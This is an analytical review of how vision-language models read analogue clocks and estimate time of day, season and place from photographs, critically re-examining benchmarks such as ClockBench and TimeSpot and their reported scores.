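GPT-o1 probably had more trouble finding the clock hands and judging where they pointed than doing the arithmetic. It read only three clocks correctly, but it answered 80% of the questions in the same paper about yearly calendars, which included finding the weekday of the 153rd day of the year. A model that can count through a calendar should be able to divide by 6 and 30. The comparison is imperfect because the model may have learned in training which weekday a date fell on.

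A larger benchmark supports this explanation. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, the FlagEval team at BAAI (2025) tested 18 models on 26 types of measuring instrument, including clocks, pressure gauges and rulers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, gave the right unit for 96.2% of the real photographs but the right value for only 30.7%. Like the model that answered "11:30", it nearly always gave its answer in the right form. It scored 80.2% on instruments with digital displays and 31.5% on those with dials. Letting models write out their reasoning before answering made little difference and sometimes lowered their scores.

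### Where 10:10 comes from

Models trained on pictures from the web probably default to 10:10. Watch advertisements have shown this time for decades, and experiments have linked it with a more positive emotional response to the product. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) reports that most clocks in the results of an internet image search are set to around 10:10, though it gives only examples and no count.

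Image generators provide indirect evidence of how strong this excess is. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 of them for pictures of three clocks in a row without specifying a time. The clocks showed 10:10 or a time close to it 72% of the time, and all three did in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 current generators for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. A quarter of the clocks still showed 10:10, and three of the generators drew every clock at that time.

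A generator is a different kind of system from a VQA model, and Cazzaniga notes that the experiment does not identify the source of the generator's default time. But generators also learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, and it is hard to see where else such a specific default would come from. The VQA model that answered "11:30" learned from photographs of everyday scenes, which contain fewer product shots. Its different default is consistent with the idea that defaults follow the training pictures, although nobody has published a count of the clock times in that data.

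### Do the wrong answers cluster?

An excess of 10:10 in the training pictures doesn't prove that it causes a model's mistakes. Wrong answers should cluster at one time if the model has learned a default, but vary if it is bad at judging angles. Comparing how often the model answers "10:10" with how often the clocks show it can distinguish the two.

The FlagEval team made this comparison using real clocks, none of which showed 10:10, and computer-generated clocks set to random times, so a model without a default answer should almost never say 10:10. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, answered "10:10" for 72.9% of the real clocks and 50.7% of the generated ones. GPT-5 did so for more than 20% of the real ones. The real set was small (the percentages fit a total of 59 clocks), but chance can't explain a result that far from zero.

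A smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered "10:10" for 23.7% of the real clocks. The two models have image encoders of the same size, but the larger one has a much larger language model. The FlagEval team suggest that the language prior sometimes leads a model to an answer that doesn't match the image. That would explain why the larger model answered "10:10" more often and was no better at reading instruments overall, with 14.5% correct on real images against 14.6% for the smaller model. Two models are too few to establish this, since they may also differ in other ways.

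The team also trained the smaller model further on computer-generated instruments, rewarding it for correct readings. Its share of "10:10" answers on real clocks fell to 3.4%. Further training can evidently weaken a default answer, but the lower share doesn't mean the model had learned to read the clocks, because it could have replaced one wrong time with many. Its scores rose substantially on generated images and less on real ones.

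The sample answers that Saxena and colleagues print show the same habit in other models. None of the six clocks showed a time within half an hour of 10:10, but 15 of the seven models' 42 answers were within two minutes of it. Qwen2-VL-7B answered "10:10" or "10:10:10" for five of the clocks and "11:11:11" for the sixth, which looks more like a pattern of digits than a reading of three hands. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-o1 also answered "10:10" for a clock without a second hand that showed 12:53. Because the researchers chose these samples as illustrations, the samples show that the default exists but not how common it is.

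When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 150 generated clocks set to random times, its answers were spread widely over the 12 hours. In *Lost in Time*, however, GPT-4o answered "10:10" or close to it for three of the six clocks. It may have a default answer for only some kinds of clock, or the difference may come from the model version or the prompt. The claim that models always answer "10:10" is therefore true of some models but too simple for others.

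### Fine-tuning and unfamiliar hands

If models fail because they have seen too few clocks at other times, more examples should help. Fu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, or training it further, on a small set of generated clocks that covered the whole range of times. Afterwards, the model's answers for new clocks of the same design were mostly close to the correct time. The researchers consider this strong evidence that a lack of suitable examples had caused the failures.

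They then tested GPT-4.1, a later model that could already read these clocks fairly well. To find out what it had learned, they made two altered versions of the clocks. In one, the whole clock was distorted, like the melting watches in Salvador Dalí's paintings. In the other, the dial was normal, but the hands were thinner and had arrowheads. They tested the model on 150 random times for each version, fine-tuned it on 300 other examples of each, and tested it again.

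| Clocks | Average error before fine-tuning | Average error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 min 52 s | 34 s | 85% |
| Distorted shape | 23 min 1 s | 13 min 4 s | 43% |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 1 h 2 min | 48 min 14 s | 22% |

The results before fine-tuning are the better test of whether skill on ordinary clocks carries over to altered ones. The skill carried over only in part, and changing the hands hurt performance more than bending the entire clock. The results after fine-tuning don't show whether training on standard clocks alone would help with altered ones, because the model had also been trained on altered clocks. Fine-tuning on 300 examples did not fix the problem with the hands.

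GPT-4.1 must have been reading the hands of standard clocks, because its average error on random times was under four minutes, far better than a default or a random guess could achieve. Fu and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized patterns in its training data and had not learned to tell the time. That conclusion is too strong if it means that the model had memorized particular clocks. It leaves open how the model told the hands apart.

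The model mixed up the hands on 45 of the 150 clocks with thin hands, with an average error of 2 hours and 48 minutes, close to chance. It identified the hands correctly on 99 others, with an average error of just under 15 minutes. The researchers could not classify the other six. The 45 clocks with mixed-up hands account for about four-fifths of the total error. The model never mixed up the hands on standard clocks.

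Fu and colleagues suggest that the model probably relied too much on thickness to decide which hand was which. On most clocks the hour hand is both shorter and thicker, so a model can do well in training by using either property. If it uses thickness, it will fail on a clock where the hands differ only in length. This is a shortcut, like answering "afternoon" because the sky is bright, but it comes at an earlier step. The model reads the angles of both hands and then swaps them in the formula.

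The experiment does not isolate thickness, because the researchers made the hands thinner and added arrowheads at the same time. To test whether the model was misjudging where the altered hands pointed, they drew clocks with only an hour hand and asked the model which of the 60 marks the hand pointed to. The average error was 6.5 degrees for normal hands and 8.1 degrees for altered ones, a difference much too small to explain errors of several hours.

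The length of a hand may also affect how well a model can judge its angle. On the altered clocks where GPT-4.1 had identified the hands correctly, its average error was 7.3 degrees for the hour hand, 5.8 for the minute hand and 4.8 for the second hand. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a blog post by synthsentience, suggests this is because models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels around the dial, but do much worse when it stops short and they have to extend the line themselves. The hour hand usually stops well inside the ring of numbers. The post is informal and not a published study, but its explanation fits the pattern of errors.

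### ClockBench

Alek Safar created ClockBench in 2025 to compare models with people on a harder and more varied set of clocks. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, it has 180 clocks, drawn from scratch so that models could not have seen them in training. The clocks have 36 different faces, with Roman or Arabic numerals and various orientations. There are four questions about each clock. The first, which determines the main score, is what time the clock shows. The others involve adding or subtracting time, rotating a hand by a given angle, and converting the time to another time zone.

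| Results | Best model | Its score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the launch in 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Later leaderboard, without 2026 models | Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% | 90.1% |

The second row comes from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the project's own website. The third comes from Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford's yearly AI report. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies GPT-5.4 High as the leading model and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came last.

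These scores should be compared with a baseline that always gives the same answer. Of the 180 clocks, 37 have hands in positions that no working clock could reach, and the correct response is to call them invalid. A model that called every clock invalid would therefore be right on 37 / 180 = 20.6% of them. The published model scores all correspond to whole numbers of clocks out of 180, which suggests that the invalid clocks count like any others. If so, this baseline would have beaten every model at the launch and 17 of the 20 on the later leaderboard. Grok 4 came partway to this baseline, calling 63.3% of the clocks invalid.

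Small differences between the lists may not mean much, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% in the first and 18.9% in the second. Larger differences within a list are more informative. On the later leaderboard, the plain version of Qwen3-VL scored 39.4%, while the "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 High 11.1%. But reasoning at length does not always lower the score, since the leader in 2026 was a model set to a high level of reasoning.

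### Newer models on ordinary clocks

GPT-5.4 High's 50.6% is the best published score on ClockBench, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) uses two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to read the time on generated clocks, along with ItsAboutTime, a specialized clock reader.

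Cazzaniga provides the best evidence of how well such models read clocks. In that study, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude 5.5 model independently examined almost 1,800 generated pictures, without being given the times requested from the image generators. Each model recorded where the hands pointed, and a program used these readings to sort every clock into a category, such as "correct", "10:10" or "hands swapped". The two models' readings led to the same category for 96.0% of the clocks in the main study and 97.3% in a second one.

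Agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because two readers with the same default would agree on clocks that both had misread. The categories are also broad, since "correct" allows the minute hand to be off by up to five minutes. The study has stronger evidence from tests in which the current generators received a drawing of the correct hand positions along with the request. All three clocks in a picture matched the requested times of 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in 75% of cases, and in 69% when the limit was 2.5 minutes. Readers who did not know those times could hardly have reported them so often by guessing or by defaulting to 10:10, so they must have read most of these clocks correctly. Some of the remaining mismatches were presumably the generators' mistakes.

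However, these clocks were easy to read. The prompts asked for a short, thick hour hand and a long, thin minute hand, which GPT-4.1 had handled well. Cazzaniga had dropped pictures of worn wristwatches and of dials without numerals because the dials came out rotated or impossible to read. The readers also gave the position of each hand separately, so they did not have to turn two angles into a time. The best recent models can therefore read a clear, upright dial with ordinary hands to within about five minutes, while the best published result on ClockBench's more unusual faces is still only about half correct.

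## Time of day and season from sky, leaves and snow

Most photographs contain no clock, so a model must judge the time of day from the light. It can judge the season from leaves, snow, clothing or the height of the sun. The rules that Manjunatha and colleagues mined from their model's answers linked bright sky to "afternoon", night sky to "night" and leafless trees to "fall".

Some of these cues are much stronger evidence than others. A dark sky almost certainly means it is night, because "night" mostly means darkness, but it is a poor guide to the hour, since Stockholm is dark before 4 p.m. in December. A bright sky favors "afternoon" over "morning" only if people take more photographs in the afternoon. Where winters are cold, "winter" would usually be a better answer than "fall" for bare trees, but some tropical trees drop their leaves in the dry season.

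### Telling the hour from the sun

In principle, a person could work out the time from the sun's height above the horizon:

sin(height) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination varies over the year from 23.4° in late June to −23.4° in late December. The hour angle is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest. Its cosine is the same at equal times before and after noon, so shadows are as long three hours before noon as three hours after. They point in different directions, but a photograph seldom shows which way the camera was facing.

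When the sun is 20° above the horizon at 50° north, roughly the latitude of Prague, the solar time is about 6:14 or 17:46 in late June and about 8:09 or 15:51 at the equinoxes. In late December, the sun never gets that high. Solar time also differs from clock time. In Madrid in summer, the sun is highest at around 14:15 because of the time zone and daylight saving.

*GT-Loc* (2025), which presents a system for predicting the time and place of a photograph, states that even a correct estimate of the sun's position gives the hour only if the day of the year, the location and the compass direction are also known. Many earlier systems therefore took the location as an input. *What Time Tells Us?* (2025) describes one that sorted pictures into 288 classes, one for each hour of the day in each month, with location as an optional input. Knowing the region helps because it is related to the length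 of the day. *GTPred* (2026) argues that methods that rely on location are of little use when nobody knows where a picture was taken.

A model given only a picture must guess the place and date before it can estimate the hour from the light. It can also use indirect evidence, such as people's clothes or what they are doing.

### TimeSpot

The most detailed recent test is *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,455 ground-level photographs from 80 countries. The researchers left out landmarks and pictures with a lot of text so that models would have to rely on light, shadows, vegetation and other physical cues. They based the labels on timestamps, GPS coordinates and calculated positions of the sun, and checked the labels by hand.

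For each picture, a model had to give the season, the month, the local time in hours and minutes, and one of six phases of the day: sunrise, morning, midday, afternoon, sunset or night. The same prompt asked about the location. A time counted as correct if it was within an hour of the true one. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers and was instructed to accept synonyms such as "fall" and "autumn".

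The prompt required models to answer every field "regardless of certainty", even when a picture did not show the hour. The scores therefore include guesses that a careful person might have declined to make.

The researchers tested 27 models, including GPT-5.2, one of the newest. They compared the models with three undergraduates and three experts (graduate students or researchers in fields such as climatology and geology).

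| Who answers | Season | Month | Time within 1 hour | Average time error | Phase of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | 27.5% (summer) | 11.2% (August) | not known | not known | 40.1% (afternoon) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.49% | 9.96% | 22.06% | 4 h 34 min | 8.52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.43% | 34.27% | 21.55% | 4 h 10 min | 44.60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.17% | 19.17% | 29.35% | 3 h 42 min | 41.66% |
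| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.56% | 19.48% | 26.22% | 3 h 36 min | 41.91% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.46% | 44.96% | 25.68% | 3 h 47 min | 64.09% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 58.02% | 38.88% | 33.74% | 3 h 58 min | 47.76% |
| o4-mini | 65.81% | 48.20% | 23.91% | 4 h 4 min | 51.79% |
| Undergraduates | 68.89% | 28.39% | 41.92% | 2 h 41 min | 77.89% |
| Experts | 86.56% | 46.06% | 57.89% | 1 h 36 min | 92.22% |

The best model on clock time, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, guessed within an hour of the correct time for about a third of the pictures, while the experts did so for well over half. Doing well on one kind of question did not mean doing well on the others. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest of the models on season and month, slightly ahead of the experts on month, but did worse than most models on clock time.

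The reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than the plain version on time (22.19% against 25.15%) and phase (36.56% against 41.92%), and the two were almost level on season and month. These results, from the researchers' own table, contradict their conclusion that models which reason before answering do consistently better.

The human scores need some caution. The researchers say all six people completed the whole benchmark, but in one place they also describe the baselines as "projected". Most of the individual scores for time and season do not match a whole number of pictures out of 1,455. For example, one expert scored 58.06%, but 844 correct pictures would give 58.01% and 845 would give 58.08%. The people may have skipped some pictures, or the researchers may have estimated the scores from a smaller sample. Even if the figures are exact, three people per group are too few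 to represent undergraduates or experts in general.

### Scores for always giving the same answer

Wasi and colleagues publish the number of pictures with each label, so readers can calculate constant-answer baselines. Of the 1,455 pictures, 584 show the afternoon, so a model that always answered "afternoon" would score 40.1% on the phase of the day. Fifteen of the 27 models scored lower.

The two sky rules mined in 2018 would do even better. A program that perfectly told dark pictures from light ones and answered "night" for the dark ones and "afternoon" for the light ones would be right for 287 + 584 = 871 pictures, or 59.9%, more than every model except Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If it also answered "sunset" whenever the sun was low, its score would rise to 74.3%, above all 27 models and close to the undergraduates' score. Both figures assume that all pictures labeled "night" look dark, which may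 not be true.

Always giving the same answer might also match the best models on clock time. The researchers do not list the hour of every picture, so this can only be a rough estimate. Suppose that sunrise pictures were taken at 6:00, morning ones at 9:30, midday ones at 12:00, sunset ones at 18:30 and night ones at 21:00, and that afternoon pictures were taken an average of one hour from 15:00. Always answering "15:00" would then give an average error of about 3 hours and 24 minutes, compared with 3 hours and 36 minutes for the best model. Different assumptions about the night pictures would change the estimate, but an error of about four hours does not prove that a model has inferred the time from the light.

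One model does seem to have given the same answers throughout. The scores of the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B match the scores for fixed answers in seven fields:

| Field | Fixed answer | Pictures with that label | Score for always giving it | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season | summer | 400 | 27.49% | 27.49% |
| Month | July | 145 | 9.97% | 9.96% |
| Phase of day | midday | 124 | 8.52% | 8.52% |
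| Continent | North America | 326 | 22.41% | 22.40% |
| Country | USA | 196 | 13.47% | 13.47% |
| Climate | tropical | 274 | 18.83% | 18.83% |
| Environment | urban | 648 | 44.54% | 44.53% |

The remaining differences of a hundredth of a point disappear if the researchers truncated their figures instead of rounding them. This is an inference from the tables, which the model's individual answers could confirm or refute, but seven matches could hardly be a coincidence. "Tropical" and "urban" are also the first options in the prompt's lists for those fields, so the wording of the prompt may have influenced the answers.

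The model's average time error fits the same explanation. With the hours assumed above, always answering "12:00" would give an average error of about 4 hours and 28 minutes, close to the model's 4 hours and 34 minutes. If that explanation is right, the model would have described a snowy night in Russia as a summer midday in an American city. Many of its answers would still be right, and its 44.53% on environment would look like some ability to recognize a city.

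A model that scores lower than a constant answer may still be using the picture. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, scored only 30.86% on the phase of the day, while always answering "afternoon" would score 40%, because afternoons make up 40% of the benchmark. Gemma was right for 61.7% of the sunrises and 56.2% of the mornings but only 22.3% of the afternoons. If all six phases are weighted equally, its average accuracy is 38.1%, compared with 16.7% for any constant answer, which would be right on only one phase.

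The researchers break down the phase scores for ten models, and the plain averages run from 28.7% to 46.5%. All ten models must therefore have got some information from the light. The plain average measures this better than the overall score, which depends mostly on how readily a model answers "afternoon".

### Mistakes about the time of day

A model can score high on one phase of the day by naming that phase often. GLM-4.5V was right for 87.9% of the midday pictures, which the researchers attribute to its use of shadows and the height of the sun. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for only 3.2% of the midday pictures but 65.0% of the morning ones. GLM-4.5V may simply have answered "midday" for many bright pictures, and Gemini "morning". Accuracy by phase can't show whether this happened, but counts of how often each model gave each answer would.

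When models gave clock times, their answers clustered at 9:00, 12:00 and 18:00. The scoring allows an error of 60 minutes, so a model that used only these times would always be wrong about a picture taken at 15:00, in the middle of the benchmark's most common phase. Rounding to the nearest hour would be harmless, because it moves an answer by at most 30 minutes.

Sunrise and sunset look alike because the sun is equally low and its light passes through a similar amount of air. In one picture from South America, confusing them produced an error of about 11 hours. Guessing the more common answer helps here too, because the benchmark contains 210 sunsets and only 47 sunrises. A model that recognizes a low sun and always answers "sunset" is right for 82% of these pictures. Nine of the ten models in the breakdown were more accurate on sunsets than on sunrises.

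Models also did poorly on city streets, where the researchers suggest that buildings make shadows harder to use. In their example, a model's answer for a Turkish street in the morning was about four hours too late. Answers could be very accurate when the light was easy to interpret, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was only nine minutes off for one sunset in an open desert.

All ten models scored between 21% and 35% on night pictures, although the phase should have been easiest to name there, because a model needs only to notice that it is dark. Wasi and colleagues report that answers for the hour of a night picture often defaulted to an evening time such as 20:30, and they suggest that street lighting hides the natural cues. Street lighting could explain a wrong hour, but it hardly explains why a model would fail to recognize night at all.

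The labels may be part of the problem. The researchers print the full record for one photograph from Poland, which gives the time as 21:36 in June and the phase as "night". At that latitude, the sun had set less than half an hour earlier, so the sky would still have been quite light. The model answered "11:00" and "morning", which is a serious mistake if the picture shows dusk but an understandable one if the camera's clock was wrong. GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.5V scored highest on night pictures, each getting 100 of the 287 right. It would be useful to know how many of the 187 that each model missed look dark to a person.

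Sun or shadows in a picture did not make models much better at telling the hour. The researchers recorded the main temporal cue in each picture, and for 573 pictures it was the sun or its shadows. GPT-5-mini was within an hour on 22.8% of these pictures, compared with 28.2% of a mixed group with no clear cue. A small InternVL model did somewhat better with sun and shadows, at 33.5% compared with 28.4%. Gemma scored about the same on both groups. If the models had been calculating the time from the sun, they should have scored noticeably higher on the pictures with sun or shadows.

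### How confident the models were

A model that guesses the hour would ideally report low confidence. The researchers measured this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into groups by the model's confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

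For the phase of the day, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.051 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.095 for Llama-3.2-90B. The researchers conclude that all the models were overconfident. But a model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. Since GPT-4o-mini was right for 31.55% of the pictures, its average confidence was at most about 37%. If the figures are correct, its confidence scores reflected quite well how often it was wrong, although its answers in the required format contained no sign of doubt.

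### Do month and season contradict each other?

Wasi and colleagues also report that models sometimes name a month outside the season they have just given. By their description, GPT-5-mini did this 25.02% of the time on one measure, which would mean that a quarter of its answers were like "winter, July" for a picture from Europe.

The figures suggest that the supposed rate of contradictions is the share of pictures for which a model named the right season but the wrong month. GPT-5-mini named the right season for 58.43% of the pictures and the right month for 34.27%. A companion measure is 0.89%. If this is the share with the right month but the wrong season, the model got both right for 34.27 − 0.89 = 33.38% and only the season right for 58.43 − 33.38 = 25.05%, which is almost exactly its supposed rate of contradictions. For InternVL3-78B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same calculation gives 30.10%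 and 18.35%, which match the published figures exactly.

So the 25.02% apparently consists of answers like "summer, June" for a photograph from July, which contain no contradiction. If Qwen2.5-VL-3B always answered "summer", "July" and "USA", it never contradicted itself. Models may still contradict themselves, and the researchers describe cases where a model called a scene daytime but gave a time late at night. Their two measures don't show how common such mistakes are.

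### The reported 0% on autumn

In TimeSpot's breakdown by season, all ten models scored exactly 0% on autumn, though this figure can't be right if the overall season scores are. TimeSpot calls the result a systemic failure and attributes it to models' poor grasp of how vegetation changes over the year. If the figure is right, it would also fit well with a rule that relies on bare trees.

The benchmark contains 335 spring pictures, 400 from summer, 399 from fall and 321 from winter. GPT-5-mini scored 43.58% on spring, 78.95% on summer and 60.31% on winter. With no correct answers for autumn, its overall season score would be:

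(0.4358 × 335 + 0.7895 × 400 + 0.6031 × 321) / 1,455 = 45.0%

The reported figure is 58.43%. The difference is about 195 pictures, so the model must have been right on roughly 49% of the autumn ones. The same calculation works for the other models.

| Model named in the breakdown | Overall score if autumn were 0% | Reported overall score | Autumn accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 45.0% | 58.43% | 49% |
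| GLM-4.5V | 45.5% | 57.55% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33.2% | 44.81% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.6% | 44.81% | 41% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Thinking | 41.2% | 51.13% | 36% |
| InternVL3-78B | 36.4% | 45.91% | 35% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 31.5% | 39.72% | 30% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 29.4% | 37.55% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 39.0% | 45.15% | 23% |
| o4-mini | 37.6% | 65.81% | 103% |

The figure for o4-mini is impossible, because even if it had been right for every autumn picture, its overall score would have been only 65.0%. The likely reason is that two rows of the breakdown are mislabeled. For eight of the ten models, the scores by phase of the day add up to the overall phase score. But the row labeled "o4-mini" adds up to 33.88%, which is Llama-3.2-90B's score, and the row labeled "Llama-3.2-90B" adds up to 30.93%, which is Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The breakdown by climate zone shows the same two mismatches,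 again to the hundredth of a point. With the labels corrected, the missing autumn scores are 28% for Llama-3.2-90B and 19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A second breakdown confirms that the error is in the season table and that the overall scores are correct. For GPT-5-mini, Gemma and InternVL3.5-4B, the researchers also report season accuracy by the main temporal cue in the picture. These groups cover all 1,455 pictures, including the autumn ones, and their combined accuracy matches the reported overall score for each model.

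The error probably arose because the dataset uses the label "Fall", while the table has a column for "Autumn". A program searching for pictures labelled "Autumn" would find none and could easily record the result as zero. The model that marked the answers is a less likely cause, because rejecting "autumn" as an answer for "fall" would have lowered the overall scores too. The project's website repeats the 0% figure without a correction.

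The recovered scores suggest that autumn is difficult, but not unusually so. Every model scored lower on autumn than on summer, and most scored about the same on autumn as on spring, or slightly higher. A high score on summer may partly reflect guessing, because models that often answer "summer" by default will get most summer pictures right and miss pictures from the other seasons.

### Snow, leaves and the hemisphere

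Snow was the most useful cue for naming a season. In the 122 pictures where it was the main temporal cue, GPT-5-mini was right 69.4% of the time, InternVL3.5-4B 64.8% and Gemma 63.9%. Across all pictures, their scores ranged from 37.6% to 58.4%. The two much weaker models came close to GPT-5-mini on snowy pictures, which would make sense if all three answered "winter" whenever they saw snow. The benchmark includes many mountain scenes, where snow can last into summer, so testing this explanation would require knowing how many of the snowy pictures were taken in winter and whether the models failed on the others.

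Snow did not help GPT-5-mini guess the time of day. Its guesses were within an hour for 18.3% of the snowy pictures, below its overall score.

The three models' season scores ranged from 41.2% to 62.2% on pictures where vegetation was the main cue. Those pictures include green leaves, colored leaves and bare branches, so the scores can't show whether models still take leafless trees as a sign of fall. A direct test would compare the models' answers on pictures of bare trees from November, January and March.

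Photographs from the southern hemisphere, where July is in winter, are another way to test whether a model understands the season or only follows a rule. A model that recognizes the place but applies northern seasons would get these wrong. TimeSpot is a weak test of this because only 137 of its pictures, or 9.4%, come from the southern hemisphere, and it has none from Africa or Australia. A model that reversed the seasons in every southern picture would lose at most 9.4 points.

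The four seasons also fit some places badly. In one published record, a photograph of a suburb in Bangladesh has the labels "April" and "spring". The model's answer of "summer" counted as wrong, although April is among the hottest months there. Almost a fifth of the pictures come from tropical climates, where the difference between wet and dry months often matters more than that between spring and summer. In these cases, an answer may count as wrong only because it was based on the visible weather and the label was based on the calendar.

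### Training on more examples

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 40% of the pictures and tested it on the remaining 60%. When they trained it to give the local time, the share of its answers within an hour of the correct time rose from 20.27% to 24.79%. They interpret this as a sign that the model got better at basing its answers on cues about time.

Before training, this model appears to have given the same answers for every picture, with a time near noon. The training and test sets have similar distributions of labels, so the model could have gained several points just by learning that afternoon pictures are more common. Comparing the trained model with the best constant answer on the test pictures would show whether it had learned to use the light.

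The researchers also report that training on one task harms the other. They attribute this to lighting, which a model should ignore when recognizing a country but use when telling the time. In their comparison, training on countries lowered the time score from 22.06% to 21.78%. That is about two pictures if the test set has 873, far too few to support the explanation. The baseline is also uncertain, because they give the untrained model's time score as 20.27% elsewhere. Compared with that score, training on countries improved the time score by 1.5 points.

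Training on both tasks together produced smaller gains than training on each alone. Time accuracy after joint training averaged 22.36% over three runs. This is better evidence that the tasks compete, but the experiment covers only one small model, which seems to have hardly used the pictures to begin with.

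## Place, number and brand from the object recognised

A model can answer many questions about a photograph by recognizing an object and giving the usual fact about it, without reading, counting or looking at the rest of the picture. For example, airliners park at airports, the word on a stop sign has four letters, and a tennis racket has a fair chance of being a Wilson.

Answering with what is usually true of a kind of object is a harder shortcut to notice than guessing the hour from a bright sky, because the usual answer is often right for nearly every object of that kind. A model that answers "4" whenever it is asked how many legs a dog has will almost never be wrong about real photographs. It makes mistakes only when an object differs from the rest of its kind, or when the fact varies from object to object, as brands do.

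### The mined rules

Manjunatha and colleagues found such rules for several types of question. The table shows the main ones, with case counts calculated from support and confidence as before. Words in quotation marks come from the question, and the objects come from the part of the picture the model attended to.

| Asked about | Cue | Answer | Confidence | Cases with cue and answer | Cases with cue (approx.) |
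|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | "where", aircraft | airport | 0.61 | 47 | 77 |
| Place | "where", giraffe | zoo | 0.54 | 29 | 54 |
| Place | "where", elephant | Africa | 0.38 | 21 | 55 |
| Place | "where", "bus", bus | downtown | 0.24 | 11 | 46 |
| Number | "how many", "spot", giraffe | 100 | 0.91 | 21 | 23 |
| Number | "how many", "stripe", zebra | 100 | 0.76 | 26 | 34 |
| Number | "how many", "letter", stop sign | 4 | 0.71 | 5 | 7 |
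| Number | "how many", "burner", stove | 4 | 0.38 | 8 | 21 |
| Number | "how many", "leg", giraffe | 4 | 0.33 | 5 | 15 |
| Brand | "what brand", tennis | Wilson | 0.57 | 12 | 21 |
| Brand | "what brand", laptop | Dell | 0.41 | 20 | 49 |
| Brand | "what brand", motorbike | Harley Davidson | 0.38 | 9 | 24 |

Only some of these answers are visible in the picture. A photograph of a parked airliner usually shows the airport too. Many elephants live in Africa, but the rule that answers "Africa" would also apply to an elephant in Thailand or in a circus. Giraffes live wild only in Africa, yet the listed rule for giraffes leads to "zoo". The model seems to have learned how people usually answered such questions in the dataset rather than where the animals come from.

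Some crowd workers probably answered "100" for stripes and spots to mean "a lot", since few would have counted the stripes on a zebra. A model that repeats the number gets full marks whenever enough workers gave that answer. The rule for giraffe spots has the highest confidence of any the researchers published.

They compare only the burner rule with the correct answers. The validation set contains 33 questions about how many burners there are, and the model's most common answer, 4, was also common among the correct answers, so the rule is not an error in this dataset. Some of the 33 questions asked how many burners were turned on, and these led to other answers, so the model did not answer "4" every time the word "burners" appeared. The rules for stop signs and giraffe legs also match the facts, but the giraffe rule could fail on a question about how many legs are *visible*, or on a picture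 with several giraffes. This may be why the model answered "4" in only a third of the cases.

Rules of this kind are most likely to give wrong answers about brand, because laptops and motorbikes come in many makes. The researchers note that the image patch in the Harley Davidson rule shows a motorbike of a different make. But the brand rules don't prove that the model ignored logos. Many Wilson rackets have a large W on the strings, and Apple laptops have a picture of an apple on the lid. A model can recognize both without being able to read. Comparing the model's answers for Wilson rackets with its answers for other rackets would show whether it used the logo.

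Like the rule from "blurry" to "movement", most of the other "why" rules depend only on words in the question. The model tended to answer "safety" if the question contained "helmet", "fence" or "orange" (as in an orange vest), "balance" if it contained "arm", and "surfing" if it contained "wet". These reasons are plausible for most pictures, so they may well be right most of the time. The weakest of these rules, from "wet" to "surfing", matches only about 8 of 24 answers.

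### What men and women are doing

The rules about activities differ by gender. For questions about what a man was doing, the researchers found rules for surfing (confidence 0.64), skateboarding (0.81), snowboarding (0.50) and playing Wii (0.46). For "woman", "girl", "lady" and "she", they found only stereotypical answers such as "texting" (0.40), even when they searched for very rare combinations. They suggest that the photographs in COCO are probably the cause, and cite similar findings about models that caption COCO images.

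The four rules for men describe 87 answers and the one rule for women describes four, but this difference doesn't show that the model treats a surfing woman differently from a surfing man. If the dataset has few questions about women on surfboards, no rule for them can reach the support threshold, even if the model answers "surfing" every time. The answers in the rules for men may also be correct, since the attended patch could show a man on a surfboard. Testing for a gender shortcut would require showing the model men and women doing the same things and comparing its error rates.

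### Naming the country but missing the spot

Current models can name a place much more precisely than "airport" or "Africa". The TimeSpot benchmark tests models on a photograph's continent, country, climate zone, type of environment and coordinates, as well as its time and season. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right country for 77.59% of the pictures, the best result of any model, and its coordinates were off by 892.54 km. Human experts named the right country for 67.89% and were off by 1,040 km. The best model therefore beat the experts on place, but every model was far behind them on time.

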